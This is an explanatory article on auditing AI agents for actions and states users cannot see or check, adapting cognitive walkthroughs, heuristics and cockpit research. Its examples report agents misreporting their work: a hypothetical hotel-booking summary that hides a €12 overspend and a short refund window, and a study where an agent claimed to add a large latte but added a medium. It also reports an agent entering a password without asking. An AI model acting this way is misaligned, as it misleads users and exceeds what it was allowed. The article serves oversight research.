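# Auditing AI agents for actions and states that users cannot observe or verify

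## What a user of an AI agent can see and check

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that pursues a task over several steps by calling other programs. Agents book travel, fill shopping carts, edit files and write code. The user is the person who gives the agent its task, and the operator, often a company, runs it. The agent's actions can also affect third parties who did not request the task. While the agent works, the user usually sees only a few status messages, followed by a closing summary. The kind of audit described below reviews the agent's steps to find places where the user could not accurately tell what the agent did, stored or changed. The evaluator conducting the audit may be a person or another program.

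### How an agent works through a task

The user gives the agent a request in ordinary language. The agent forms a plan, sometimes as a written list and sometimes only as a choice of what to do next. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. The program returns a result, which the model uses to choose the next call, and this repeats until the model treats the task as finished. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes tools as both sensors, through which the agent perceives part of the world, and effectors, through which it changes that part. A call that fetches weather data uses a tool as a sensor, while a call that saves a chart to the user's disk uses one as an effector. Effector calls usually matter more for an audit because the changes they make remain after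 the conversation ends.

During a task, the agent may consult or add to its memory, which is the information it keeps from earlier tasks. At the end it writes a report, which is whatever it tells the user about its work. "State" means what is true of the agent and the systems it works on at a given moment, such as the contents of its memory, a shopping cart or a file.

Beyond what appears on screen, the agent's tool calls and their results are recorded in order in a trace. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), following a scheme from the AI company Anthropic, also includes the model's reasoning steps and the intermediate states of the environment. Other papers call the trace a log, a transcript or a trajectory. In practice, it is often less complete. Some model providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, according to *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents.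 The trace then contains the agent's actions but no readable reasoning.

How much of this reaches the screen is a design decision. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025, among them OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use tool, and catalogued what a designer can choose to show:

- where on the page the agent is acting, and a description of each action
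- its reasoning, including sources and uncertainty
- the next step, or the whole plan and any changes to it
- whether it is running, finished or waiting for the user
- a history of past actions that the user can reopen

A product may show users a lot of information about what an agent is doing or almost none, but even with a lot, users still have to guess at much of it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists intermediate plans, uncertainty, conflicts in memory, tool failures and the activity of sub-agents among the things a user cannot access directly. The user has to infer them from visible actions, logs, status signals, explanations and outcomes.

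### A hotel booking in seven steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel stay for two people for three nights, costing at most €450 in total, and to enter it in the user's calendar.

| Step | What happened | What the screen showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read a preference saved from an earlier task. | Nothing |
| 2 | One of two booking sites timed out. The agent continued with the other. | "Searching hotels" |
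| 3 | It counted 3 × €146 = €438 and left out a tourist tax of €4 per person per night. | "Comparing prices" |
| 4 | Two hotels matched. It took the one whose free cancellation ends in 24 hours. | "Comparing prices" (unchanged) |
| 5 | It paid with a stored card. | "Booking" |
| 6 | It added the stay to a shared calendar, which emailed four colleagues. | "Adding to calendar" |
| 7 | It reported to the user. | "Booked a refundable hotel for €438 and added it to your calendar" |

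The tax comes to €4 × 2 people × 3 nights = €24, so the stay costs €462, which is €12 over the limit. The rest of the final message is defensible if read literally. The hotel is refundable, but only for one day, and the event is in one of the user's calendars, but four other people share that calendar. An agent could write this message without meaning to deceive, and a user who reads only the last line has no particular reason to doubt it.

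The problem is worse if the user discovers the tax late. They can fix the mistake with a free cancellation if they notice within a day, but not if they find out at the hotel's front desk.

### Observable and verifiable

An action or state is observable when the interface shows it in a form and at a time that let the user notice it. It is verifiable when the user can check it against evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account. An action or state can have either property without the other, although people tend to group both under "transparency".

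The user can verify step 6 but cannot observe it. The calendar exists apart from the agent, and anyone who opens it can see that colleagues share it, but nothing on the screen gives the user a reason to check.

The reverse is common when agents run code, because the user can see a step without being able to check its effect. Say an agent writes a script to tidy a folder, runs it, and displays both the command and the line "temporary files removed". The user cannot tell from the folder whether the script removed only temporary files, because deleted files leave nothing there to inspect. *AgentSpy* makes the general point that users see the result and the agent's log of its own actions, but neither shows what the programs it ran actually did. The log is evidence only to the extent that the agent is cooperative. The paper's answer is to apply fixed rules to system-level activity, which produces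 a record that does not depend on the agent's account.

People who build agents seem to make a similar distinction. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports interviews with early adopters who build systems of several cooperating agents. Transparency sometimes meant a clear visual display of what the agents were doing, but for one participant it meant having the means to evaluate the output critically, such as metrics, fact checkers or bias-detection tools. Another valued step-by-step traces mainly for going back to pinpoint where something happened, which is closer to accountability than to watching the agents work.

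The distinction matters most when repairing an agent. A better status line ("Adding to the team calendar; this will email four people") would fix the problem in step 6 if it appeared before the emails went out. It wouldn't fix the problem with the script, because the user would still have only the agent's report to rely on.

### The gulf of evaluation

Interface researchers named the user's difficulty long before language models. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) observed that people hold goals in their own terms, such as a letter that looks right, while a machine has only physical variables and states. This mismatch creates two gaps. The gulf of execution lies between the goal and the operations that would achieve it. The gulf of evaluation runs from the state of the system back to the goal, and is the distance between what the system has done and what a person can tell it has done.

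Norman divides the crossing into four segments. The system displays some output, the user perceives it, the user interprets it, and the user compares that interpretation with the original goal. A break in any segment is enough to leave the user with a wrong picture, and the hotel booking has one in each:

- *Display.* Step 1 has no display at all.
- *Perception.* Steps 3 and 4 share one unchanging message, so even an attentive user perceives a single event.
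- *Interpretation.* The user reads "refundable" as most travellers would and does not learn that the refund expires tomorrow.
- *Comparison.* The user compares €438 with €450, does the comparison correctly, and reaches the wrong conclusion.

The cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators put fixed questions to every step of a task, is one way of looking for such breaks systematically.

Norman adds two complications that apply to agents. First, results can be delayed. His refrigerator had two interacting controls and needed 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, by which time he might have forgotten what he had changed. An agent's user is worse off, because they never knew the sequence of actions. Second, intentions have levels, and each level needs its own check. A person who wants a letter to look better decides to use block paragraphs, and then to replace one formatting command with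 another. An agent generates most of these lower levels itself. If it books a hotel but exceeds the user's €450 limit, checking only that a hotel was booked will miss the failure. Norman was already worried in 1986 about "overautomation", which turns the user into a passive observer with no control over which operations take place or how.

Putting more information on the screen does not necessarily close the gulf. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) gives the example of someone who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising but has a gauge that shows only the current level. The gauge provides the information needed, but the user has to watch it over time and work out the rate mentally. A hotel page reading "€146 per night, tourist tax €4 per person per night" would have the same defect, because the user wanted the total price and would have to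 calculate it.

Hutchins and colleagues also contrast interfaces that describe the results of an action with interfaces that show the objects themselves, so that the user sees the file or the chart change. By 1985 design was moving toward showing the objects, but an agent that reports in prose moves back toward describing results. If the agent writes "Booked a refundable hotel for €438", the user can only believe it or go and check. The hotel's own confirmation page would at least let the user see the booking itself, with its total and cancellation deadline.

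An agent's choices are harder to evaluate than its actions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) applies Norman's term to an agent whose work the researchers had divided into steps, with an explanation beside each. Participants liked this and said it made checking easier. But one complained that the agent never explained why it chose one option over others, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions. Step 4 of the hotel booking is this kind of choice, and a line reading "Selected hotel" would show the user that the agent had made it without giving them enough information to judge it.

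### Losing track of an agent in practice

Liang and colleagues saw things similar to the hypothetical hotel example happen on a live website. For the last part of their study, they built AgentUXlab, a tool that lets designers decide what an agent shows and when it asks for input, and gave it to 14 people at a large technology company. Their jobs ranged from software engineering to project management, and four had never used an agent or seen one demonstrated. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, split evenly among an introduction, designing an agent for a popular coffee chain's website, and an interview. Participants ran their prototypes on the real site, logged in to a real account with payment details attached.

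Although the participants paid close attention, many could not follow what the agent was doing. The paper lists seven of the 14 as losing track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. It also lists seven, including five of the same people, who missed quick actions and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One of these expected one item in the cart at checkout and found four. Another had left the on-page previews of the agent's actions switched off and did not notice it adding four croissants.

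Some of this came from having too little on the screen. A participant whose design showed only the names of actions asked for drinks with oat milk, watched the agent open one menu category after another, and could not tell whether it was working properly. Participants also had too much to follow, because the web page changed on one side while messages and reasoning scrolled past on the other. Seven participants paused the agent to catch up, and one stopped following the chat and watched only the page.

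The displayed reasoning was also unreliable. When a participant asked for a large latte, the agent put a medium in the cart but stated in its reasoning that it had added a large. The cart showed the actual size, so a user who relied on the more detailed reasoning would have been misled. In another session, the agent entered the account password to make a purchase without asking, which the participant called "definitely not the most comfortable thing". Step 5 of the hotel booking, which involved the stored card, is similar.

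It is unclear how far these findings apply to ordinary users. The participants worked in technology and were probably better than average at following an agent, so the findings may understate the trouble ordinary users have. They may also overstate it, because the participants were watching their own half-hour prototypes, which a finished product should outperform, and worked under time pressure on a single task. The counts are of participants whom the researchers noticed having trouble, not an error rate. Liang and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as hypotheses for controlled studies, which are also needed to test whether fuller displays help people find errors.

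### What a user needs to be told

In December 2024, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI made an early attempt to say what information should pass between users and agents, setting out twelve challenges in their communication. They started from common ground, an idea from the study of conversation that two parties can work together only if each has some evidence that the other has understood. Five of the challenges are questions the agent has to answer for the user.

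- **What can the agent do?** The hotel user needed to know beforehand that the agent could spend money and write to a shared calendar.
- **What is it about to do?** The authors want the agent to ask permission before actions that are costly, irreversible or likely to violate the user's preferences. Payment is the obvious case.
- **What is it doing now?** An answer lets the user step in while stepping in still helps, for instance when one of two booking sites drops out.
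- **Were there side effects?** Their example is an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card, because the card brings a better deal. The four emails are a milder version.
- **Was the goal achieved?** The user needs enough information to check this, which for a complex task can take considerable effort.

Three more challenges concern what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, the preferences it should respect, and what to do differently next time. The remaining four apply to all communication in both directions. The agent should help the user verify its behaviour, behave consistently, choose a suitable level of detail, and draw on the right past interactions. The last of these covers the saved preference in step 1.

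More detailed reports can make an agent's actions harder to verify. The paper describes an agent that manages a user's social media accounts and reports every draft, schedule change and trend. Among dozens of updates, the user misses the important one, which is that a post was moved to coincide with a sensitive industry event. The agent disclosed the change, so it would pass a simple check of whether the information appeared on the screen. But the change was not observable by the definition above, because it did not appear in a form the user could be expected to notice.

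The list is based on its authors' experience of building agents and on earlier research. Many of its examples are imagined, and the authors say it is not exhaustive, but it still applies well. The coffee-shop participants who could not tell whether the agent was running lacked an answer to the third question, and the croissants fall under the fourth. However, the questions are meant for designers, and they give evaluators no procedure for finding the step at which a particular agent left one unanswered.

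## Walking through each step as the user would see it

Usability specialists can turn questions like these into a procedure without recruiting any users. In an inspection, people who know about interfaces go through the interface themselves and predict where users will have trouble. In *Usability Evaluation with the Cognitive Walkthrough*, Rieman, Franzke and Redmiles (1995) wrote that tests with real users were the most comprehensive form of evaluation, but were expensive and needed at least a working prototype. Teams therefore tended to run them at the end of a project, when changes were costly, and often ignored the recommendations. An inspection needs only a mock-up, so a team can do one while the design is still easy to change.

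The case is stronger for agents. Liang and colleagues needed a live shop and a real account for their sessions. An evaluator with a saved trace and a copy of the status messages can examine a payment without making one, and can review the same run after every redesign.

Inspection can also find failures that users cannot report. Someone who asks for a hotel under €450, reads "€438" and goes back to work would tell a researcher that everything went well. An evaluator who compares the trace with the messages can see that this user is mistaken and identify the step where the mistake began.

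### How the original walkthrough works

Clayton Lewis, Peter Polson, Cathleen Wharton and John Rieman introduced the cognitive walkthrough in 1990 for "walk-up-and-use" interfaces such as cash machines, which people have to operate without training. According to the Usability Body of Knowledge's *Cognitive Walkthrough*, a reference page for practitioners, people thought the first version required a substantial background in cognitive psychology. A later version came with detailed forms and instructions, which made it nearly as complex as before. In 1994 the same four researchers wrote a "practitioner's guide", which became the main reference.

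The method is based on a theory of how people learn a system by exploring it. As Rieman and colleagues summarise it, the user sets a goal, such as checking a document's spelling, and searches the interface for available actions. The user then selects the action that seems likely to make progress, performs it, and checks the system's response for evidence that it worked. A realistic task takes many rounds of this. Experiments with newcomers to graphical interfaces gave the theory some support. People scanned for a well-labelled action, took it, and scanned again. They tried labelled menu items and buttons before unlabelled objects, and were reluctant to search beyond the menus and controls in front of them.

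Evaluators need three things before they start:

- a description of the users and what they already know
- one or more representative tasks
- a list of the correct actions for each task

People new to the method often skip the list of correct actions. They try to work out the interface themselves and then evaluate the trouble they had. Evaluators are supposed to know the correct actions already, so that they can ask whether the described user would find them.

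The interface's designer usually does the walkthrough with a few colleagues, one of whom keeps the discussion moving while another takes notes. At each action, they try to tell a believable story about why this user would take it. Rieman and colleagues stress that the group does not try to predict everything a user might do. If everyone agrees that the user would take the correct action, the group moves on. If not, they test the story with four questions from the 1994 guide, which appear in DePaul University's *Cognitive Walkthrough* in roughly this form:

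1. Does the user have the right aim in mind at this point?
2. Can the user see that the interface offers the correct action?
3. Will the user connect that action with what they want to happen?
4. After taking the action, can the user tell that the task has moved forward?

Suppose the user were booking the hotel by hand, and the correct next action was to tick a filter labelled "Flexible rate", which hides non-refundable rooms. The user wants a refundable room and will see the filter at the top of the page. But they may think "flexible" refers to the dates and leave the box unticked. The evaluators' story fails at this step because the user may not connect the label with their goal.

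The note-taker records this as a failure story, with the action, the question it failed, and the reason. If an action passes every question, a short success story is enough. The group also writes down its assumptions about the user and any other problems it noticed. It leaves redesign until after the session, because groups that start fixing the label tend not to reach the end of the task. A simple fix in this example could be to change the label to "Free cancellation".

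### When the agent takes the steps

Nobody seems to have published a cognitive walkthrough for software that acts on the user's behalf. Some researchers have used language models as the evaluators, which is a different idea. Rizzo, Marchigiani and Andreadis rebuilt the walkthrough around Norman's model of action in 1997, so changing the questions has a precedent. The questions below are an adaptation, and nobody has tested them against what users of agents notice.

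Three of the original four questions concern how the user finds and chooses an action, so they don't apply to a step that the agent takes. The remaining question, about feedback, becomes harder to answer. A user who has just clicked "Pay" knows what they did and is waiting for a response, but when the agent pays, the user may not know that anything happened. The screen therefore has to show both the action and its result.

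It therefore makes sense to split the feedback question into parts and put them to every step the agent takes:

- **Notice:** will the user notice that the agent has taken this step?
- **Interpret:** will the user understand correctly what the step did?
- **Judge:** will the user be able to tell whether it serves their goal?
- **Stop or undo:** will the user know how to stop or reverse it while that is still possible?

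The first three follow Norman's account of how people get from a system's output back to their own goal. Stopping and undoing are actions by the user, so the original questions about controls apply to them. The user has to want to stop the agent, see a control for doing so, and recognise that it will stop the agent. The original questions also apply unchanged wherever else the user acts directly, for instance when writing the request or answering a request for permission.

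The evaluators' materials change too. An agent has no single list of correct actions, since it may book the same hotel by different routes on different days. Evaluators instead use the trace of an actual run and a record of what the screen showed at each moment. They therefore walk through mistakes as well as correct actions, whereas the original method covered only correct actions. Each walkthrough covers one run, so the team needs to include some runs in which things went wrong. If it examined only a run in which both booking sites responded, it would learn nothing about how the interface handles a timeout.

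Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a step. DePaul University distinguishes three levels of detail for ordinary walkthroughs, from single clicks and key presses, through actions such as selecting a link, to whole activities such as logging in. At the finest level, an agent's trace may contain hundreds of events, most of which don't matter to the user. At the coarsest level, the whole booking is one step, which makes the missing tax easy to overlook. A reasonable rule is to start a new step wherever the agent could have acted differently in a way the user would have cared about.

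### The walkthrough applied to the hotel booking

The evaluators begin by describing the user, who in this example travels a few times a year and has used the agent twice. The user works in another window while the agent runs and looks over from time to time. The user knows that hotels set cancellation deadlines, but not that the agent saves preferences between tasks. The agent's window has a stop button throughout the task.

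| Step | Notice | Interpret | Judge | Stop or undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads a saved preference | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Continues after one site times out | Notices a search, not the timeout | No, assumes a full search | No | Can stop, but sees no reason to |
| 3. Leaves out the tourist tax | Notices a comparison, not the omission | No, assumes full prices | No | Can stop, but sees no reason to |
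| 4. Chooses the hotel with a 24-hour deadline | No, the message does not change | No | No | Can stop, but sees no reason to |
| 5. Pays with the stored card | Probably | Perhaps not, "Booking" could mean a reservation | No, the screen shows no total | Can cancel for a day, but does not know the deadline |
| 6. Adds the stay to a shared calendar | Yes | No, assumes only they can see it | Believes so, wrongly | Can delete the event, but not recall the emails |
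| 7. Reports to the user | Yes | No, misreads "refundable" | Believes so, wrongly | Does not know the deadline |

The user cannot tell that the agent read a saved preference, because the screen doesn't show it. This step matters even though reading a preference changes nothing outside the agent, because the preference could have decided which of the two hotels the agent chose. If it was out of date, the user would get the wrong hotel without knowing there was a preference to correct.

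During the search and the comparison, the user sees messages that are true but too general. "Searching hotels" is accurate whether the agent is searching two sites or one. The stop button is in plain view but close to useless here, because the user has no reason to press it. An auditor using a checklist of interface features would probably still give the design credit for it. Mistakes would also cost the least to correct at this stage, because the agent hasn't spent any money yet.

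A written failure story is most useful at the calendar step. The note-taker might write: "The user sees 'Adding to calendar' and thinks of the calendar as their own, since they described it that way in the request. They have forgotten that the team shares it. They see nothing wrong, and by the time the message disappears, four colleagues have an email." The story assumes that the user has forgotten who shares the calendar, and the note-taker should record that assumption next to it. Another group might reasonably decide that this user would remember. Evaluators disagree about such things, and some variants of the method, such as GenderMag, give them a detailed persona to reason from.

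The calendar entry and the final report seem to be more serious failures than those at the earlier steps, a difference that a simple count would miss. At the earlier steps, the user knows little and might admit it if asked. At these two, the user has noticed the message, understood it in a natural way, and confidently drawn a false conclusion. A user who is satisfied with that conclusion will not check it, though an unsure user might.

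Going step by step also shows where a repair would help most. Before paying, the agent could stop and display "Total €462 with tourist tax, €12 over your limit. Free cancellation for 24 hours. Book?" This one checkpoint would deal with the omitted tax, the choice of hotel and the ambiguous "Booking". It wouldn't help with the calendar, which needs its own warning before the emails go out.

However, the agent may have no total of €462 to display, because it left the tax out of its sum. The evaluators know about the tax only because the trace includes the hotel's page. If the trace held only the agent's summary of that page, they would make the same mistake as the user and pass the step. A walkthrough can establish whether a user would notice and understand a message, but evaluators need separate evidence to check whether the message is true.

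A walkthrough also makes the interface look better than it is, because evaluators can study the screen at each step for as long as they like, while the user may have two seconds and another window open. In the coffee-shop study, even people who were watching missed quick actions. Evaluators can partly correct for this by noting how long each message stayed on the screen, and by answering "no" to the question about noticing if a user who looked over once a minute would probably have missed the message. The result is still a prediction about a described person and doesn't estimate how many real users would fail.

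### Pilots and automated aircraft

Aviation had a version of this problem decades before AI agents. An autopilot has modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, and it can change mode without a new command from the pilot, for example on reaching a selected altitude. A pilot who misses the change will expect the aircraft to do one thing while it does another, which researchers call mode confusion. The hotel user is in a similar position because the system changes its own state and the person responsible has to notice the change on a display.

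*Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit* (Sherry, Polson and Feary, 2001) describes the pilot's side of this work in five stages. The pilot translates the task into terms the automation can handle, finds the right page or panel, puts the data in the required format, and enters it. The pilot then has to "verify and monitor" by checking that the automation accepted the entry, that it is carrying out the intended task within acceptable limits, and that the result satisfies the goals of the flight. An agent's user needs much the same checks. In the hotel booking, a user who confirmed that the agent had understood the request and reserved a room would find nothing wrong unless they also compared the full cost with their limit.

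Sherry and colleagues list displays that make pilots calculate or remember things to infer what the automation intends as a common design error. Their examples of a good display and a missing one both come from the descent. A green arc on the navigation display shows the aircraft's future path in terms of the pilot's task, which is to cross a certain point at a certain altitude. But no display compares the aircraft's current and future energy with its limits, so pilots have little to guide them in using airbrakes or thrust to adjust the arc. They rely instead on cautious descents and rules of thumb. For the hotel user, the equivalent of the green arc would be a running total, with tax, next to the €450 limit.

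Their findings on memory suggest that users may fail to stop or undo a step if they have to remember how. An analysis of 102 tasks on the Boeing 777's flight management system found that 74% required the pilot to have memorised a sequence of actions, as did 46% of the tasks that pilots perform infrequently. Sherry and colleagues estimate that people have a less than 50% chance of completing a step they rarely do when nothing on the screen prompts them. Users rarely cancel an agent's purchase, so evaluators should count an undo command in a settings menu as a failure, even if the user saw it during setup.

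Polson, one of the walkthrough's inventors, had by then brought the method into this field with Smith in *The Cockpit Cognitive Walkthrough* (1999). Sherry and colleagues list it among the techniques for analysing how far a task depends on memorised action sequences. By that description, it was still mainly about the pilot's actions, as the original was about the user's. It is a good precedent for applying walkthroughs to people who supervise automation, but a weaker one for asking about every step the automation takes.

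A later NASA report, *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2019), focuses more on the crew's attention, awareness and understanding than earlier aviation work did. There is a theoretical reason for treating these separately from the task itself. Adams and Pew argued in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that staying aware of a situation competes for mental resources with whatever the person is doing.

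If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty for users of agents. Monitoring is part of a pilot's job, yet pilots still need 12 to 18 months of regular flying to become skilled with the automation, according to research that Sherry and colleagues cite. The hotel user has had no training and handed over the task to do something else, so an interface that requires them to monitor like a pilot has probably already failed.

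### Heuristic evaluation

A walkthrough follows one task closely and can miss problems outside it. The main alternative is heuristic evaluation, which Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich developed around 1990. Experts judge the whole system against a short list of general principles, or heuristics, and note where it violates them. One of Nielsen's heuristics, visibility of system status, requires a system to keep users informed about what is happening through suitable and timely feedback.

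*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four techniques, each used by a different group to evaluate the same software product before its release. Heuristic evaluation by several specialists found the most serious problems with the least effort, ahead of walkthroughs, written guidelines and tests with users. Gray and Salzman questioned the validity of such comparisons in 1998, and people operated the product themselves, so the study does not settle which method would work better on agents.

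*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of heuristics for agents. The Carnegie Mellon University team searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. They removed papers that had no human users, gave no evidence for their claims, or were otherwise off topic, which left 106 of the 216 results. Four authors coded these papers, the first author identified 15 recurring themes, and the team turned the themes into candidate principles. Three authors then tried the candidates on current agents, and the team dropped one that concerned the design process rather than the agent's behaviour.

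The resulting 14 principles cover four periods: the start of use, the interaction itself, the longer term, and what happens when things go wrong. Some are close to an audit's concerns, such as setting accurate expectations, letting users override the agent at any point, and making its intent transparent. Others cover questions that a walkthrough of a single booking would never reach, such as whether people become unhealthily dependent on an agent over months, or whether it behaves consistently enough for them to learn what to expect from it.

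Three evaluators applied the principles to nine products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, the general-purpose agent Manus, the personal finance assistant Pine AI and the companion service Character.ai. Each product took about an hour and a half. The evaluators used it first as a newcomer and then as a returning user, looking at how it adapted and handled errors. For each principle, they decided whether it applied to the product, collected examples of adherence and violation, and rated the product from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). The team then met to review the findings and resolve disagreements.

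ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, followed by Claude's chat product at +0.64 and Claude Code at +0.43. Character.ai (−0.36), the academic search tool Consensus (−0.31), Pine AI (−0.25) and the mental health agent Ash (−0.20) scored lowest. The evaluators scored the products lowest on preventing unhealthy dependency, with an average of −1.22.

Transparency of intent is one of the principles about the interaction itself, the group that the nine products followed most consistently. Yet Zhu and colleagues also name it among the principles that products in sensitive or high-stakes areas were most likely to violate, and they want designers to treat it as a non-negotiable requirement in those areas. A reassuring average across products can therefore hide a weakness in the ones that handle people's money or mental health.

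The principle requires designers to make the agent's reasoning and intentions visible, but to fit the amount of explanation to the task and the user. Seven papers support it, of which three mainly argue for or propose an approach and four report results. For example, explanations of an agent's behaviour improved people's performance, most of all in complex systems. Another result is that implicit communication can improve the outcome of a task while leaving people with a poorer understanding of it, which is a problem for anyone who judges an interface by the outcome.

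An agent could fully satisfy the principle of transparent intent and still leave much of the hotel problem unsolved. It could have displayed "Looking for the best refundable room under €450", which states its intent clearly, and still have left out the tax. None of the 14 principles directly requires that users be able to check what the agent did or changed. The closest is the principle on shared control, which the paper suggests assessing partly by whether users can inspect the agent's actions.

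The scores deserve caution, mostly because the same team wrote the principles, revised them after trying them on products, and then did the rating. At the meeting after the ratings, the team also reworded principles that had turned out to be ambiguous, so the exercise meant to demonstrate the principles was still changing them. The team, which calls the work an early demonstration, used no outside evaluators and did not compare the ratings with problems that actual users had.

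Three people evaluated the products, but each published score is one evaluator's rating, and the authors report no measure of how far the three agreed. With at most 14 ratings per product, changing one rating by one point moves the average by at least 0.07. That is more than the gap between Ash and Pine AI, so their order at the bottom of the ranking means little. The gap between Claude Code and Ash is much larger, and a few stray ratings could not explain it, but a strict evaluator might if different people rated the two products.

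One objection to Zhu and colleagues' principles is that many of the 106 papers they draw on studied scripted or rule-based agents that predate current language models. They reply that the principles reflect the relationship between a person and an agent rather than the technology behind it. This is plausible for a principle like setting expectations. It is less convincing for transparency, because a scripted agent has a fixed set of things to disclose, while a current one may take hundreds of steps that its designers did not foresee.

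The other objection is that principles are too vague to guide technical work. The paper says that principles alone are not enough and suggests turning them into measurements. For shared control, an evaluator could test whether users can interrupt or redirect the agent. For dependency, an evaluator could count features such as flattery and exaggerated claims. The paper offers no such measurement for transparency of intent. An evaluator who applied that principle to the hotel booking would still have to work out which of the agent's choices the user needed to see, and when the screen should have shown them.

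## Mapping the agent's decisions to what the screen shows

*Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, published in April 2026, proposes a procedure for deciding which of an agent's choices to show, and when. Victor Yocco, a user experience researcher at the business software company ServiceNow, wrote it for Smashing Magazine, a trade publication for web designers. He thinks teams tend to go to one of two extremes. The "Black Box" hides everything behind a message such as "Working", which leaves users feeling powerless. The "Data Dump" streams every log line to the screen, and users ignore it until something breaks, and by then they lack the context to fix it.

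*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using agents such as Manus, reports that users had trouble understanding what the agents did and why. Yet one user noticed the volume of progress reports and wondered whether hiding the logs would make the agent faster.

Yocco proposes telling users about the moments when the system makes a judgment, and his Decision Node Audit is a method for finding them. The audit starts from the program's internal logic, so engineers have to take part, whereas a cognitive walkthrough starts from the screen and examines how a user would interpret it.

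### The eight steps

Yocco illustrates the audit with a team building a tool that searches contracts for lawyers.

1. Gather the people who know the product. Here they are a designer, a product manager, a researcher, a practising lawyer and the engineer who wrote the text-analysis code.
2. Draw the whole process, from the user's first action to the final result. The lawyer uploads a fifty-page PDF, the system converts it to text and scans it for liability clauses, and the matching paragraphs turn yellow.
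3. Find the unclear points, where the system compares options and none is a perfect match. Converting the PDF follows strict rules, so the team sets it aside. Finding a liability clause takes guesswork, because every firm words them differently.
4. Identify the "best guess" steps by checking whether the system uses a confidence score. These are the decision nodes. The interface should tell the lawyer that a highlighted paragraph is a possible match, and should not present it as the definitive clause.
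5. Examine each choice. The engineer explains that the system scores each paragraph's similarity to standard clauses from the firm's past cases.
6. Write a message that describes what the system is doing at that point, such as "Comparing document text to standard firm clauses to identify potential liability risks."
7. Put the message on the screen in place of the generic "Processing PDF".
8. Check for trust, by making sure the messages give users a simple reason for any wait or result.

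The team then holds a "logic review" with the lead system designer to confirm that the software can report these moments. Yocco often finds that the software returns only a general "working" status, and he tells designers to insist on a specific signal for each change of activity. Engineers and writers keep a shared spreadsheet that matches each technical code to the words the user will read.

He also describes a real team whose agent reviewed vendor contracts behind a progress bar labelled "Reviewing contracts", which users hated. The audit found a point where the agent had to decide whether a 90% match with the company's liability rules was good enough. The new message read "Liability clause varies from standard template. Analyzing risk level." The second sentence only describes an activity, but the first is better than most status messages because it reports a finding that the user can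 check by opening the contract.

### Impact and reversibility

An agent may make dozens of small choices during one task, so the team sorts the decision nodes by how much they matter and whether the user can reverse them. Each combination gets its own kind of display:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | Act, then leave a brief notice or log entry (renaming a file) | Confirm, with a simple undo option (archiving an email) |
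| **High impact** | Act, notify the user and keep a trail to review (sending a draft to a client) | Show the intended action and wait for explicit permission (deleting a server) |

The display for high-impact, irreversible actions is an "Intent Preview", which Yocco (2026) had described two months earlier in *Designing For Agentic AI*. It summarises the plan in plain language and lets the user proceed, edit the plan or take over. This makes it a checkpoint, and it is also relevant to who authorised an action. Yocco reserves it for a few actions because users tire of alerts, though there are also formal models of how often an agent should ask.

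The archived email and the draft to a client seem to be in the wrong places in the table. A user can move an archived email back to the inbox but can't take back a draft that a client has read. The draft's placement matters for the hotel booking, because a team that treated the four calendar emails the same way would tell the user about them only after they had gone out.

The February article is stricter. It makes the preview "non-negotiable" for a financial transaction of any amount and for any action that shares information with other people, while the April article allows a trading agent to act without pausing up to a set sum. The two differ on the hotel payment, which is large enough to matter but can be reversed for a day. The April table would require only a notification and a trail, whereas the February rule would make the agent ask first, which would serve this user better. The February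 article also calls for the screen to show how long an undo will remain available, which would have told the hotel user about the 24-hour deadline. The April table leaves this out.

### The "Wait, Why?" test

Yocco's "Wait, Why?" test is meant to find important moments that a team misses at the whiteboard. A user thinks aloud while watching the agent complete a task, and the researcher marks the time whenever the user asks something like "Is it stuck?" or "Why did it do that?" Each mark suggests a moment that needs a message.

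In one such study, people watched a healthcare scheduling assistant book an appointment while the screen stayed still for four seconds. They consistently asked whether it was checking their calendar or the doctor's. Yocco split the wait into two steps, with one message about checking the user's calendar for open times and another about syncing with the provider's schedule to secure the appointment. He reports that this reduced the anxiety users expressed, but gives no figures.

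The test needs few resources and, unlike the walkthrough, uses real people. But it can only detect confusion that users are aware of. The hotel user might well ask "Is it stuck?" while the first booking site times out, but would be unlikely to ask about "Adding to calendar" because they would think they understood it.

### An insurance claim with fifty logged events

The main case in the April article is an insurer that Yocco gives the pseudonym Meridian. Its agent handles initial accident claims. A customer uploads photos of the damage and a police report, and the agent returns a risk assessment and a proposed payout range. At first the screen showed only "Calculating Claim Status". Customers grew frustrated and were unsure whether the agent had read the police report, which contained mitigating circumstances.

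The audit found three steps that depended on probabilities. The agent compared the photos with typical crashes to estimate the repair cost, scanned the police report for words that affect liability, and matched the claim against the terms of the customer's policy. Each step got its own message, such as "Assessing Damage Photos: Comparing against 500 vehicle impact profiles."

The system logged more than 50 events for every claim, and the rest of the work was deciding which to leave out. The team hid a routine server check because it was technical and didn't matter to the customer. It kept the comparison of the repair estimate with the car's book value because that affects the payout.

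Yocco says the new messages restored users' confidence, even though the process took as long as before. He publishes no outcome figures, such as the number of customers, their confidence before and after the change, or the number of errors they caught. He also doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the result.

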